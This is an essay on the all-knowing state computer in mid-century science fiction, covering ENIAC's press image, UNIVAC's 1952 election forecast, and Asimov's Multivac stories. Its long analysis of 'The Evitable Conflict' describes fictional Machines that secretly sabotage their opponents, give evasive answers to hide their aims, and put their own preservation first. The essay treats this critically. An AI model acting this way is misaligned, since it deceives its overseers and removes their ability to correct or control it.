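# The Infallible Computer as Adviser to Humanity in Mid-Twentieth-Century Science Fiction

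## Giant computers in fact and in fiction, 1945 to 1970

Between about 1945 and 1970, many science fiction writers imagined a computer as large as a building or a city, to which a whole society brought its hardest questions. A government usually owned it, and specialists fed it data. Citizens and presidents asked it how to avoid a war, how to run the economy or whom to elect. They normally followed its advice because they believed it had no feelings to cloud its judgement and made no mistakes. The best known is Multivac, which appears in a loose series of stories by the American writer Isaac Asimov. Kurt Vonnegut, Philip K. Dick and the British novelist D. F. Jones invented others. Some of the stories end with a revolt or a machine that nobody can switch off, and others with a stable and prosperous world.

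Many of the stories involve a danger to a whole society or to the human species, such as world war, economic collapse or extinction.

### The machine oracle

A convenient name for such a computer is a machine oracle. Four features identify it. It answers questions, so its normal output is advice. It serves a whole society, not one owner or laboratory, and people normally follow its answers. The characters believe that it has no feelings, and so no favourites, fears or ambitions. They also believe that it never errs, though the plot may prove them wrong about either belief.

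The mathematician Marcia Ascher surveyed computer stories for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962). In one comic story, "Alicia Marches on Washington", a woman tries to return $86.16 that the tax office refunded to her in error. She works her way up to the boss, which turns out to be a computer and tells her that it does not make mistakes. Ascher thought the portrayal unfortunate, and thought the story had probably reached more readers than any other in her survey because it ran in *The Saturday Evening Post*.

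The rebellious robot is an older figure than the machine oracle. It has a body, or an army of bodies, and does its harm by force. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an artificial brain builds robots three hundred feet high to conquer the world. A machine oracle has no limbs, at least at first, so any power it has comes from people who act on its answers.

A computer can also be a tool, when somebody gives it a definite job, looks at the result and remains answerable for the decision. The same hardware could be a tool in one society and an oracle in another, and Ascher found a story about this difference. In "Graveyard of Dreams" a young man comes home from studying computers on Earth to a planet whose people are hunting for a giant computer that they think is left over from an old war. He realises that they want "a machine god that they can bring all their troubles to" rather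 than a tool.

### Why the computers were huge, single and state-run

The real computers of the 1940s were enormous and rare. The most famous was ENIAC, an American electronic calculator. Engineers at the Moore School in Philadelphia began building it in secret for the Army in 1943. The computer scientist Dianne Martin (1995) reports in *ENIAC*, her study of the machine's press launch, that it weighed 30 tons, covered 1,500 square feet and used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, the glass switching components that preceded transistors. It came too late for the war, and its first job, in November 1945, was to calculate whether a proposed design for a hydrogen bomb could work.

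The Army showed ENIAC to reporters on 14 February 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks told them that he was going to add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button, and the machine finished before they looked up. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to land, and a person with a desk calculator needed three days for the same calculation. UNIVAC, a commercial machine, followed in 1951. Its first customer was the US Census Bureau, and it became famous when it forecast the presidential election on television in 1952. Radio & Television News (1957) called UNIVAC a "lineal descendant" of ENIAC.

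Members of the public could not use these machines by themselves. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949), the first popular book on computers, listed the four mathematicians, four operators and two maintenance men who kept one of them running around the clock. In 1946 John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, explained to a schoolchild who had written to him that the machine could do arithmetic but not algebra. Someone had to work out beforehand which arithmetical steps it should carry out. A member of the public who wanted an answer therefore depended on a government that could afford the machine and a small staff who knew how to put the problem to it, and the fiction kept both arrangements almost unchanged.

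The literary historian H. Bruce Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, argues that writers imagined colossal computers because real ones were gigantic, and that they sometimes gathered all of a society's computing into a single central machine. This must be a large part of the explanation, but the dates do not quite fit. A. E. van Vogt's serial *The World of Ā*, with its building-sized Games Machine, ran from August to October 1945, months before the public heard of ENIAC. (Harvard's Mark I, a slower electromechanical calculator, had been on view since 1944.) ENIAC seems to have confirmed a picture some writers already had, and to have added the Army, the specialists and front-page coverage to it.

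Few writers imagined anything but giant computers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* observes that they mostly failed to foresee the microprocessor, citing John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959), where programs still come on punched cards in 2044. The main exception was Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (March 1946), published within weeks of ENIAC's unveiling, which puts a networked machine with a screen and keyboard in every home. Hardly anyone followed him, perhaps because a plot is easier to build around a single giant computer that the characters can believe or switch off.

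### How the machine got its reputation

Martin sorted the words used in the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles on ENIAC from 1946 and 1947. Speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness came up repeatedly. The *Los Alamos Times* wrote that ENIAC covered the ground of a human calculator "without a single one of many mistakes he might make". On 12 March 1946, less than four weeks after the press conference, a Philadelphia newspaper ran a cartoon of government officials standing in front of ENIAC, waiting for it to solve the problem of prices and wages. The cartoon already shows three of the four marks of the machine oracle, and the fourth appears in the headlines.

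The engineers had made no such promise. The War Department said that ENIAC did not replace original thinking. When the London *Times* called it an electronic brain, the British physicist Douglas Hartree, who had used the machine, wrote to the editor to object. Martin argues that the press nevertheless established the image of an "awesome thinking machine", which opinion surveys still found in 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991.

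She has better evidence for the headlines than for their effect. The clippings come from the papers of a single lawsuit over the computer, and she assumed that they were representative. The earliest survey came seventeen years after the press conference. By then the public had also seen many films, cartoons and magazine stories about electronic brains, and no survey could separate their influence from that of the headlines. The belief that machines are infallible is also much older than ENIAC. Franklin quotes Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a man hidden inside it because it sometimes lost, whereas a "pure machine" would always win.

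### Hopes and fears after Hiroshima

Science fiction writers had written about atomic energy for years before August 1945, when the bomb suddenly made them respectable. It also frightened them. *The Triumph of Prophecy*, by the historian Albert Berger (1976), describes a run of stories from the next few years in which disaster looks almost certain. In "Nightmare" (1946), Chandler Davis compared the situation to driving a truck too fast down a mountain road that kept narrowing, with neither science nor business nor government able to supply the brakes.

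Berger found that few of these writers thought anyone could prevent war, and that they had a low opinion of politicians. They offered gadgets instead. In George O. Smith's "The Answer" (1947), the United Nations stops a dictator with a worldwide letter-writing campaign. His clerks file the letters until the plutonium in the paper reaches critical mass and explodes. Berger fairly calls this attitude naive about politics. His subject is the bomb, not the computer, but a machine that takes decisions away from politicians would fit the same attitude well, as another technical device for a political problem.

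It is harder to say how far the reading public shared the mood. Paul Brians's *Nuclear Holocausts* counts the novels, stories and plays in English about nuclear war and its aftermath, and finds that seldom more than two dozen were published in a year. Most were science fiction, and few had many readers. Losing one's job to a machine was probably a more immediate fear for most people. Cartoonists drew bosses who no longer needed their staff to think because the office had an electronic brain for that. According to Penn State, the business-machine companies found the image damaging enough to answer it with a publicity campaign that included testimony before Congress. Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), is about this second fear. In it, a few technocrats have real work, everyone else does make-work or serves in the army, and political power rests with a central computer called EPICAC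 XIV.

The hopeful view of giant computers drew on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener brought to a wide public in 1948. The name comes from the Greek for the steersman of a ship. In feedback, a system measures the result of its action, compares it with its target, and adjusts. A thermostat controls a room's temperature this way, and the human body controls its own. *Cybernetic Imaginations* (Fryers and Harmes, 2026) reports that science fiction writers took up the idea almost immediately. Its attraction was the possibility that an economy, like an animal or a gun-aiming device, works by feedback, so that a computer with enough data might steer it past slumps and wars.

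A steersman is slightly off course most of the time, and reaches harbour because he keeps noticing and correcting his errors. Cybernetics likewise offered a good way to correct errors, not a way to avoid them. This matters for the stories because people who believe their computer is never wrong have little reason to look for the errors that feedback depends on.

### The magazines

Most of the stories first appeared in American monthly or bimonthly magazines, of which the most important in the 1940s was *Astounding Science Fiction*. John W. Campbell, who had himself written several stories about thinking machines, edited it from the late 1930s until his death in 1971, by then under the title *Analog*. Berger notes that Campbell wanted fiction set in the near future that extended existing technology and scientific theory. A computer that managed the world's economy met those requirements if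 the author could make it sound like something engineers might build. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which four regional computers known as the Machines manage the world's economy, appeared in *Astounding* in June 1950.

Writers could soon publish in two rival magazines as well: *Galaxy*, which began in 1950 and often ran social satire, and *If*, which began in 1952. *If* published the Multivac story "Franchise" in 1955 and Harlan Ellison's savage computer story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" in 1967.

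### From mad brains to *Colossus*

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the artificial brains of the early pulps, the cheap fiction magazines of the 1920s and 1930s, tended to go mad and turn on their makers. Some were kinder, including Campbell's. The encyclopedia's *Technocracy* entry lists Nat Schachner's "The Robot Technocrat" (1933), in which a computer that can predict the future helps to set up a technocracy, a government of technical experts. This computer is very nearly a machine oracle, and it owes nothing to ENIAC or Hiroshima. The story was published during the Great Depression, when the crisis was economic.

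Stories of friendly computers peaked after the war. Asimov was their steadiest advocate, and Mark Clifton and Frank Riley's *They'd Rather Be Right* (1954) defended the computer as firmly as he did. Franklin dates the turn toward hostile computers to the 1960s, when stories of computers that seize power or destroy humanity flourished. His examples include Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which a computer gains control over people, and Ellison's story, in which the merged war computers of three nations kill everyone except five people, whom they keep to torture. The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) added HAL, a spaceship's computer that becomes psychotic.

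Ascher's survey fits this dating rather well, since she wrote it in 1962, before the turn. She reported that the machine that dominates its makers "no longer seems to be a major theme". In most of the stories she had read, people instead remained responsible for creative work, for how the computer was used and for instructing it carefully.

Still, there are many exceptions, and a story's date is a weak guide to how it portrays its computer. *Player Piano* is as bleak as anything from the 1960s, and Francis G. Rayer's *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (1951) already has a revolt against a ruling machine. Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* came out in the same year as *Colossus*, and its central computer is the rebels' friend.

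Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980), the largest survey of this fiction, covers 225 works, mostly short stories, from 1930 to 1977. Warrick divided their worlds into isolated systems (one or two characters with a single problem), closed systems (static societies, most of them dystopias) and open systems (worlds that change as people learn). According to the publisher's abstract, reprinted in xirdalium's blog post *cybernetic science fiction*, she ended by condemning "the pessimism and poor science" of much post-war writing. She may well be right about the science, but her complaint about pessimism is partly a product of her scheme, in which she seems to have ranked open systems highest because people and machines get along in them. Her categories do not help much in judging whether characters had good grounds to trust their computer, which is a separate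 matter from whether the story is gloomy.

### Multivac, and the choice of stories

Asimov used Multivac in more than a dozen stories between 1955 and 1983. He modelled the name on UNIVAC, which he thought meant a machine with one vacuum tube, and chose "Multi" to suggest many. UNIVAC actually stands for Universal Automatic Computer. Details vary between the stories, but Multivac belongs to the government, answers questions, and usually lies deep underground for safety. In the earlier stories only trained people can work its complicated consoles, while in some of the later ones anybody can question it.

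Asimov changed Multivac's details to suit the plot. In "Franchise" the public believes it is half a mile long and three storeys high. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) it fills Washington, D.C. In "The Last Question" (1956) it is the first in a line of computers that lasts ten trillion years. Its duties vary from settling an election after questioning one voter to managing most of human life. Multivac is more a stock device than a character with a history, so its reliability in one story is not evidence of its reliability in another.

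The stories discussed below come largely from the surveys in the Encyclopedia and by Franklin and Ascher. Each has a computer with most of the four marks, or a similar machine that makes a useful contrast, and a plot that shows the results of trusting it. This selection favours stories that anthologists and historians remembered, and it says little about the average magazine story of 1955. Warrick's list, by comparison, has 225 titles. The stories are also mainly American and British. Examples from other countries include Stanisław Lem's fiction in Poland, Dino Buzzati's *Il grande ritratto* (1960) in Italy and the Soviet novel *World Soul* (1964) by Mikhail Emtsev and Eremei Parnov. Writers in Warsaw or Moscow may not have meant the same thing by a state computer as writers in New York did.

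## The argument for letting a machine decide

Characters in these stories seldom explain why they obey a computer. Most of them grew up with the arrangement. Their reasons come out in scattered remarks, which together amount to one argument:

1. Wars and slumps come from ignorance, passion and partial interests (interests that favour one person, class or nation over the rest).
2. The machine has the data, and it has no passions or interests of its own.
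3. Its designers built it to serve human welfare.
4. Its judgement is better than any human being's.
5. So humanity should follow it.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual. A historian could dispute the first, and an engineer could investigate the second. Premise 3 seems factual too, since it concerns what the designers did, but to define "welfare" someone had to answer the moral questions of what a good life is and how to weigh one person's good against another's. Premise 4 is factual only where people agree on the aim. If the aim is to feed everyone with the least waste, anyone can compare the waste before and after the machine took over. But nobody can measure whether people would be better off in cities or on farms until someone has said what is good about each.

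The conclusion, 5, is a moral claim, and it follows from the other four only if people ought to leave a decision to whoever would make it best. Hardly anyone believes this about ordinary life. A surgeon who is right about an operation still has to ask the patient. Defenders of the machine can answer that wars kill people who never chose them, and that the right to make one's own mistakes matters less when one mistake could end the species. This may be why so many of the stories involve a crisis that threatens civilisation.

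### Four Machines and some small mistakes

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" presents the argument most fully. It is set in 2052, when a single federation governs the Earth and each of its four Regions has its own Machine. The federation's chief executive, World Co-ordinator Stephen Byerley, has asked the robot psychologist Susan Calvin for help.

Byerley begins with his version of premise 1, which he bases on history rather than on human greed and stupidity. Every period, he says, has had a quarrel that people thought only force could settle. Europeans fought over whether the Habsburgs or the Bourbons would rule the continent, then over whether it would be Catholic or Protestant. The wars never settled these questions, but society changed and people stopped caring about them. Each conflict looked inevitable but was not, hence the story's title. In the twentieth century, however, the quarrel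 was about economic systems and both sides had atomic weapons, so humanity might not have survived until thePquestion stopped mattering.

On Byerley's account, the world avoided this atomic war because robots and space travel made the quarrel between Adam Smith and Karl Marx seem unimportant, and both economic systems adapted until they were nearly the same. People built the Machines afterwards, in case the new robot economy produced troubles of its own. The case for the Machines therefore rests partly on wars that have not happened and might not have happened even without them.

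Even so, the Machines have an excellent record as economists. Famine and unemployment have disappeared. Nobody cares who owns the factories, because every owner would run them as the Machines direct. People comply without police enforcement because, Byerley says, they know it is the wisest course.

Now small things are going wrong. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 long tons, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain has fallen behind, and a food plant in Tientsin, China, is laying off workers. Deseret News (2026), in a magazine essay that opens with the story, writes that the Machines "are starting to glitch". Byerley fears this too. The errors do little damage, but the Machines should not make any, and he expects the wars to return if people lose faith in them.

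### Byerley's investigation

Byerley first asked Vincent Silver, the research director of the company that makes the robots, who told him that the circuits could not be at fault and that no human being could check them. A team of mathematicians had spent years designing an artificial brain, which they used to design a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps. Byerley then had the steel figures fed back to the Machine and asked it to explain the discrepancy. It answered, "The matter admits of no explanation."

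Next he tours the Regions and finds that none of his four deputies is worried. Ching Hso-lin, in Shanghai, looks after 1.7 billion people who live largely on flavoured yeast. Waste in his Region has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of production to just under a tenth of one per cent, which Ching attributes to the yeast industry's twentyfold growth. He mentions as a curiosity Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant failed when a more efficient rival opened in the same city. The Machine had allowed the rival plant but had not warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge.

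Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, blames the canal's delay on its engineer, Francisco Villafranca. After a cave-in, Ngoma's staff put Villafranca's data through the Machine again and got a different answer from the one he had used. Villafranca swore he had followed the Machine's first answer faithfully, and resigned. Ngoma does not believe him. In Geneva, Madame Szegeczowska suspects that the northern company running the mercury mine never consulted the Machine at all.

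Hiram Mackenzie, in Ottawa, is the only deputy with technical training, and he rules out false data because a Machine compares each figure with all its other data. If it is given an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, it will not produce an answer. It would accept false data only as part of a complete, self-consistent set of falsehoods, and Mackenzie thinks inventing such a set is beyond human ability.

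Byerley is left with disobedience. The Machines have good data and give good answers, he decides, and somebody is ignoring them. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small northern group of industrialists who resent being "the Machine's office-boy". Five directors of World Steel belong to it. So do Villafranca, Vrasayana and at least one of the men behind the mercury mine. Byerley believes that they want to discredit the Machines and seize power in the confusion. He proposes to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and require an oath of non-membership from anyone who wants an executive or technical job. (American readers in 1950 knew about loyalty oaths.)

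### Calvin's inference

Calvin tells him that it will not work, because disobedience cannot produce the errors either. When an executive departs from his instructions, the Machine allows for it next time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a steel director always makes 10 per cent more than he is told to, and that the world needs 110,000 tons. If the Machine tells him to make 100,000, he will produce the amount the world needs while thinking he is defying the Machine.

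If the circuits are sound, the data are good and disobedience cancels itself out, the errors must be deliberate. Calvin points to the people who suffered from them. Vrasayana has lost his factory and Villafranca his canal, the northern company is losing the mine, and the steel directors are losing control of their industry. Byerley had suspected the Society's members of sabotage, but Calvin concludes that the Machines are targeting them. She argues that economic upheaval harms humanity most, and that nothing would cause more of it than destroying the Machines. So the Machines protect themselves by easing their enemies out of positions where they could do damage.

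She also reads the Machine's strange reply as a refusal to admit an explanation, not a claim that none existed. The Machine refused because people would be unhappy and their pride would suffer if they knew that the Machines were directing their future. She suggests that humanity might be happiest as farmers, in one vast city, or under a rigid caste system. Only the Machines know, she says, and "they are going there and taking us with them."

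Byerley calls this horrible. Calvin replies that it may be wonderful, since from now on every conflict is avoidable and only the Machines are inevitable. The story ends as the fire in Byerley's study goes out. EBSCO, in its guide to Asimov's robot stories, describes the outcome less cheerfully, saying that the Machines make human conflicts avoidable while making themselves indispensable.

### From a human being to humanity

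Calvin's conclusion depends on a change to the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that govern most of Asimov's robots. Schools Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007) traces them to his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others.

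Asimov thought of the Laws as engineering. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards like any other machine, and that he had wanted robots who were "sympathetic because they couldn't help it". This is the strongest form of premise 3, because a robot built this way could not lose its good intentions, as a human ruler might.

The First Law protects each individual human being, and a machine that plans the economy of half of humanity could hardly follow it literally. Whatever the machine recommends, some factory closes and somebody loses a job, and if it recommends nothing, people go hungry. Calvin reasons that since a Machine works for all humanity and not for any single person, the Law must become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." (Asimov's later novels have a similar rule, the Zeroth Law.)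 In defence of the revised Law, any ruler or planner has to work with some rule like it, and a Machine that refused to hurt anyone would be useless.

But the change lets the Machines do far more than close a factory. They may harm particular people for the general good, though Calvin adds that they would do so only minimally and only to save a greater number. The change also leaves very little of the Second Law, which lets a robot disobey an order only if it would bring harm to a human being. Such harm is usually easy to recognise. But if harm means anything that is bad for humanity in the long run, almost any important order might qualify, and the Machine decides which ones do. Calvin expects this to happen to Byerley's ban on the Society. Although he is the highest official on Earth, she predicts that he will find himself hampered at every turn.

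Self-preservation also moves from last place in the Laws to first. Calvin says the Machines' "first care" is to preserve themselves, for humanity's sake. This undermines premise 2, because the Machines now have a stake in one of the questions they judge, whether there should be Machines at all. They may want to survive only for the good of others, but human rulers have often said the same about themselves.

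Nobody in the story chose the wider Law. The engineers built in the original one, and Calvin infers the wider one during an evening's conversation, from the Machines' role and a few business failures.

### Whether humanity ever had a say

Byerley objects that if Calvin is right, then the Society for Humanity is right too, and people have lost control of their future. Calvin answers that they never had control. They were always subject to climate, war and economic forces that they did not understand, and the Machines now understand those forces.

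This is partly true. An unemployed steelworker in 1932 had not chosen the Depression and would probably have swapped it for the Machines. But nobody planned the Depression, and it did not work against the people who tried to end it. People can study a drought or a slump, argue about it and prepare better for the next one. The Machines respond to opposition by removing it, and Calvin herself says that no one can stop them. Byerley's own history also includes an example of people having a say, since he attributes the end of the colonial wars to nationalism outside Europe, where the colonised peoples decided they could do without their rulers.

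Consent is a harder problem for Calvin. The public in 2052 accepted the Machines only as economic planners. By her account, the Machines have gone beyond answering people's questions and are steering civilisation as a whole, perhaps toward a caste system. The public did not consent to that by accepting the planning of steel and yeast, and no one can consent to it now because the Machines keep it secret.

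The secrecy follows from the Laws. If the truth would make people unhappy, telling it would harm them, so the Machines must hide it. Calvin uses the same reasoning in "Evidence", the story before this one in Asimov's collection *I, Robot*, when she describes an ideal robot statesman. It could not be cruel, corrupt, stupid or prejudiced, and it would retire after a decent term to spare people the hurt of learning that a robot had ruled them. But when the truth is hidden for people's own good, they cannot find out whether hiding it is good for them. A broken Machine would make small errors and fail to explain them, and a hostile one might too. Calvin has no test that would tell either from a kind one. In the book, she reveals the secret to an interviewer five years later.

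The Machines treat their opponents more mildly than Byerley would have. He wanted to bar every member of the Society from responsible work, while the Machines move a few men to lesser jobs. But none of these men hears an accusation or gets a chance to answer it. Villafranca's case is the most troubling. If Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth when he said the Machine gave him a bad figure. The canal caved in, and when his superiors checked, the Machine gave them the correct figure. In that case, he lost his post and his good name for an error he had not made. Ngoma remembers that nobody died, but causing a cave-in to demote an engineer seems dangerous.

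Calvin's theory also leaves out the layoffs at Tientsin, which were among the errors that first alarmed Byerley. Asimov never connects them with the Society. They may be a side effect of some other move, or just a mistake.

She admits that she is guessing, and tells Byerley he had better rely on a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Earlier that evening, however, she had told him that this experience hardly applied because the Machines have no personality, which made her one method "virtually useless".

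Readers tend to believe her because they know the Laws. Roger Clarke, who traced the Laws' reception, quotes Asimov as saying that many other writers took them for granted and expected readers to do the same. This is reasonable within the fiction, where the Machines mean well because Asimov decided that his robots must. But the plot is therefore not evidence that a real designer could produce such goodwill. Ilya Surov (2024), in *Законы робототехники Азимова* ("Asimov's Laws of Robotics"), notes that many people who discuss the ethics of artificial intelligence treat the Laws almost as commandments, although attempts to apply them run into fundamental difficulties.

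The public has seen the Machines feed the world, so it has good reason to trust their advice on steel and yeast. But nobody has comparable evidence that the Machines know what kind of civilisation people should live in, or that they should be the ones to choose it. Calvin extends the trust to these questions by relying on the Laws and a good deal of confidence.

### Lem's praise and a more suspicious reading

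Stanisław Lem, who admired little American science fiction, admired this story. He reportedly praised its central theme as valuable both for futurology, the study of possible futures, and on empirical grounds. The praise fits the aim of his long study of the genre, *Fantastyka i futurologia* ("Science Fiction and Futurology"). Lem (1970) explained in the preface that he was searching science fiction for traces of real foresight. He had read some 62,000 pages of it in books alone, but by his own account still felt he had seen only a tiny part of the genre.

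By that standard the story deserves the praise. Asimov saw in 1950 that a society might come to depend on a system too complicated for anyone to check, and that this might happen because the system produced good results rather than by force. But a forecast can be valuable even if the outcome is undesirable, so Lem's approval of the theme does not commit him to Calvin's view that the outcome may be wonderful.

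A reader might distrust the argument because of who makes it. Calvin says in "Evidence" that she likes robots much more than people. In that story Byerley's opponents accuse him of being a robot, and Calvin thinks they were right, though he had his body destroyed at his death and no proof exists. If she is correct, the conversation that decides whether humanity should accept rule by machines is between a robot and a woman who prefers robots to people. No ordinary citizen of 2052 takes part in it. The reader knows the Society for Humanity, the one group that objects, only through officials who think its members are cranks or plotters.

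It is hard to say how far Asimov intended this. Googe (2017), in a thesis on the robot stories, argues that Asimov kept his faith in technology through the Second World War and still thought it could help humanity and even prevent conflict. That suggests he was largely on Calvin's side, and he does give her the last word. But Byerley is horrified, and nothing in the plot proves him wrong.

### A machine that needs permission

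Mark Clifton and Frank Riley's *They'd Rather Be Right*, a four-part serial in *Astounding* in 1954, also has a benevolent computer that knows better than people do. The computer, Bossy, cannot help anyone without their cooperation.

At the end of an earlier story, Bossy was dismantled to calm a frightened public. According to EBSCO's *They'd Rather Be Right by Frank Riley*, the novel is set in America in 1985, where an oligarchy suppresses original thought. Joe Carter, a telepath, helps two professors, Billings and Hoskins, escape from government agents with their computer. They try it on their landlady, Mabel, and she becomes young again.

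The treatment is a kind of psychotherapy for the whole body. Menon, in *Exhuming “They’d Rather Be Right”*, quotes the novel's explanation that each cell has something like a mind and memory of its own and picks up its own inhibitions. Bossy relieves the cells of these inhibitions. The reader-reviewer jfrantz (2012), in *The Forever Machine* (the novel's other title), adds that Bossy's builders have given it every known scientific fact and nothing else, which lets it help willing patients shed the false beliefs and prejudices that are ageing them. Patients who insist they were right all along get no benefit, and the title *They'd Rather Be Right* refers to people who would choose being right over staying young.

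Bossy may know better than anyone alive, but it only makes an offer, which each person can accept or refuse. Its patients know beforehand that they will have to give up their certainty. In Asimov's story, people keep their pride, because the Machines take care not to hurt it, but lose control of their future without knowing it. Clifton and Riley's machine therefore does much better than Asimov's Machines on consent and openness.

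Bossy's treatment has a different weakness, because it changes the beliefs a patient would use to judge whether it had worked. Mabel's new youth is good evidence that the treatment worked on her body, but it doesn't show that all the opinions she lost were false. Somebody also had to choose the facts Bossy was given, and educated people in 1954 were certain of some things that turned out to be wrong.

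*They'd Rather Be Right* shows little patience with doubters. An entry on the novel in a history of Gnome Press, which published the book edition, calls it perhaps "the purest distilled essence of Campbellian 1950s agitprop", a reference to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*. That is harsh, but the story is rigged so that anyone who disagrees with Bossy must be clinging to a prejudice, since Bossy holds only facts. This leaves no way to tell a patient with a sound reason to think Bossy had made a mistake from one who was too vain to be cured.

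## What "never wrong" means and who could check it

Before people can catch a computer in a mistake, they have to know what would count as one. Characters who call a machine infallible may mean any of four things:

- It is always correct. Every answer matches the facts, whatever data the machine received. A single wrong answer disproves this.
- It is correct given its data. It draws the right conclusion from what people tell it, so any error is theirs. To disprove this, somebody has to show that the data were good and the answer was wrong anyway.
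- It is correct on average. It makes mistakes, but fewer than anyone else would, and when it puts the chance of something at 70 per cent, that thing happens about 70 times in 100. Only a long series of answers can test this.
- Nobody has ever shown it to be wrong. This depends on the people who check the machine as much as on the machine.

A machine is infallible in the strict sense only if it is always correct. A machine that is merely correct given its data can still give a disastrous answer, for instance if its staff falsify the data, as they do in Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War". A lack of known errors doesn't prove that a machine is infallible, because a bad machine that nobody checks has no known errors either. Characters in the stories tend to conclude that the machine can't make a mistake because they have never seen it make one.

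### Election night, 1952

On 4 November 1952 the American network CBS used UNIVAC to forecast a presidential election on live television. Polls suggested a close race between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. Broadcasters were nervous about any forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952*, they had embarrassed themselves in 1948 by predicting a landslide for Thomas Dewey, who lost.

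According to IEEE-USA InSight, the program compared the votes from each place with a forecast based on past elections, and applied the difference to places that had not yet reported. Suppose, using invented figures, that its forecast gave Eisenhower 48 per cent in the towns that counted first, and he got 54. The program would add about six points to its forecast for Oregon, where nobody had counted a vote.

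Ira Chinoy (2010), in *Battle of the Brains*, his dissertation on that night, compared the participants' accounts with recordings of the broadcast. UNIVAC made its first forecast from 3,398,745 votes, when commentators expected a total of 55 to 60 million. It gave Eisenhower 43 states and 438 electoral votes, and Stevenson 5 states and 93 electoral votes. It put the odds on Eisenhower at 100 to 1 or better. (Some copies of the printout show "00 to 1", because the programmers had not left room for three digits.)

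The television audience did not see this forecast. The team running UNIVAC for its manufacturer, Remington Rand, found it unbelievable, partly because it gave Eisenhower southern states that had barely begun to count. The team members were exhausted and had never had time to test the whole procedure on earlier elections. They looked for a programming error, found none, and then weakened the part of the program that applied the early swing to other places.

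Chinoy found no clear evidence that CBS knew about the machine's first forecast. In the usual version of the story, which he called "cartoon-like" in Maryland Today, the network refused to believe the forecast, which turned out to be right.

The forecasts that viewers did see were worse. At about 10:30 UNIVAC predicted 314 electoral votes for Eisenhower. An hour later it predicted 270 for him and 261 for Stevenson, at odds of 8 to 7, although reporters could see that Eisenhower was winning easily. By midnight the odds were back above 100 to 1. Arthur Draper, a Remington Rand executive, then told viewers about the forecast they had missed. "It was right, we were wrong," he said, and promised to believe the machine next time. His company was trying to sell UNIVACs, and his explanation protected the product by blaming its operators.

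The first forecast was only four electoral votes off the actual result, which Vice reports was 442 to 89, because errors in at least six states happened to cancel out. UNIVAC gave Stevenson five states worth 93 votes, but he won nine worth 89. At least one of the five must therefore have gone to Eisenhower, which means UNIVAC also missed at least five of the states Stevenson won. It predicted about 19 million popular votes for Stevenson, and he got about 27 million.

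After midnight UNIVAC was still projecting that Stevenson would win Massachusetts, though three of the state's newspapers had called it for Eisenhower. Remington Rand later discovered that its team had been entering wrong figures for the state all night. An engineer could fairly say that the machine had been correct given its data, but this would not have helped a viewer who wanted to know who had won.

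The odds are harder to judge. A 100 to 1 favourite will almost certainly win, but a 3 to 1 favourite usually wins too, so Eisenhower's victory does little to show which figure was more accurate. Checking that would require a long run of similar forecasts, and UNIVAC had made no earlier ones on television.

I don't blame the team for doubting an untested program, but they could have checked it better. Chinoy points out that they compared the forecast with their expectations rather than with other news from the same evening. The *Hartford Courant* had called Connecticut for Eisenhower at 7:40. At 8:35 the analyst Samuel Lubell told CBS radio listeners that Eisenhower would "crack the South", so anyone in the room with a radio could have learned that a landslide was plausible. UNIVAC's forecast probably came after both reports, despite what participants later remembered, because CBS's running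 total did not pass 3 million votes until shortly before 9:15.

### Forecasts that change the result

If CBS had broadcast the first forecast at once, people in California could still have voted. Some of Stevenson's supporters might have stayed at home, making the landslide bigger, or some of Eisenhower's might have stayed at home because they thought he no longer needed them. Announcing a forecast can help to make it come true, in which case it is self-fulfilling, or help to keep it from coming true, in which case it is self-defeating.

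The effect on one election would probably have been small. It is much larger for a machine oracle, because people normally act on its forecasts. Suppose a computer publicly predicts that a sound bank will fail on Friday, and the bank fails that day because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Suppose it also predicts a famine for next year, and the government ships in enough grain to prevent it. Anyone who only compared forecasts with events would count the bank forecast as correct and the famine forecast as wrong. But the bank would have survived without the forecast, and the famine warning saved lives.

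A better forecast would state its condition, for example that there will be a famine unless the government ships grain. But if the government ships the grain, nobody learns whether the forecast was true. The only direct test is to ignore the machine occasionally and see what happens, which no decent government would do when the forecast is for a famine.

### An election with no count

In Asimov's "Franchise", published three years after UNIVAC's broadcast, Americans no longer hold elections. Norman Muller's father-in-law, who is old enough to have voted, explains that computers learned to forecast the result from early returns, then from fewer and fewer of them, until Multivac could do it from one person. In 2008 that person is Norman, from Bloomington, Indiana.

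The law requires Norman to accept. He is not sure he wants to, because people will blame him if the winner turns out badly. Multivac already has enormous amounts of data about the country and needs him only for some attitudes it cannot work out itself. It asks him questions such as what he thinks of the price of eggs, and he never names a candidate. Multivac uses his answers and its other data to work out who would have won, and that person takes office. Norman goes home proud that through him the people have exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise".

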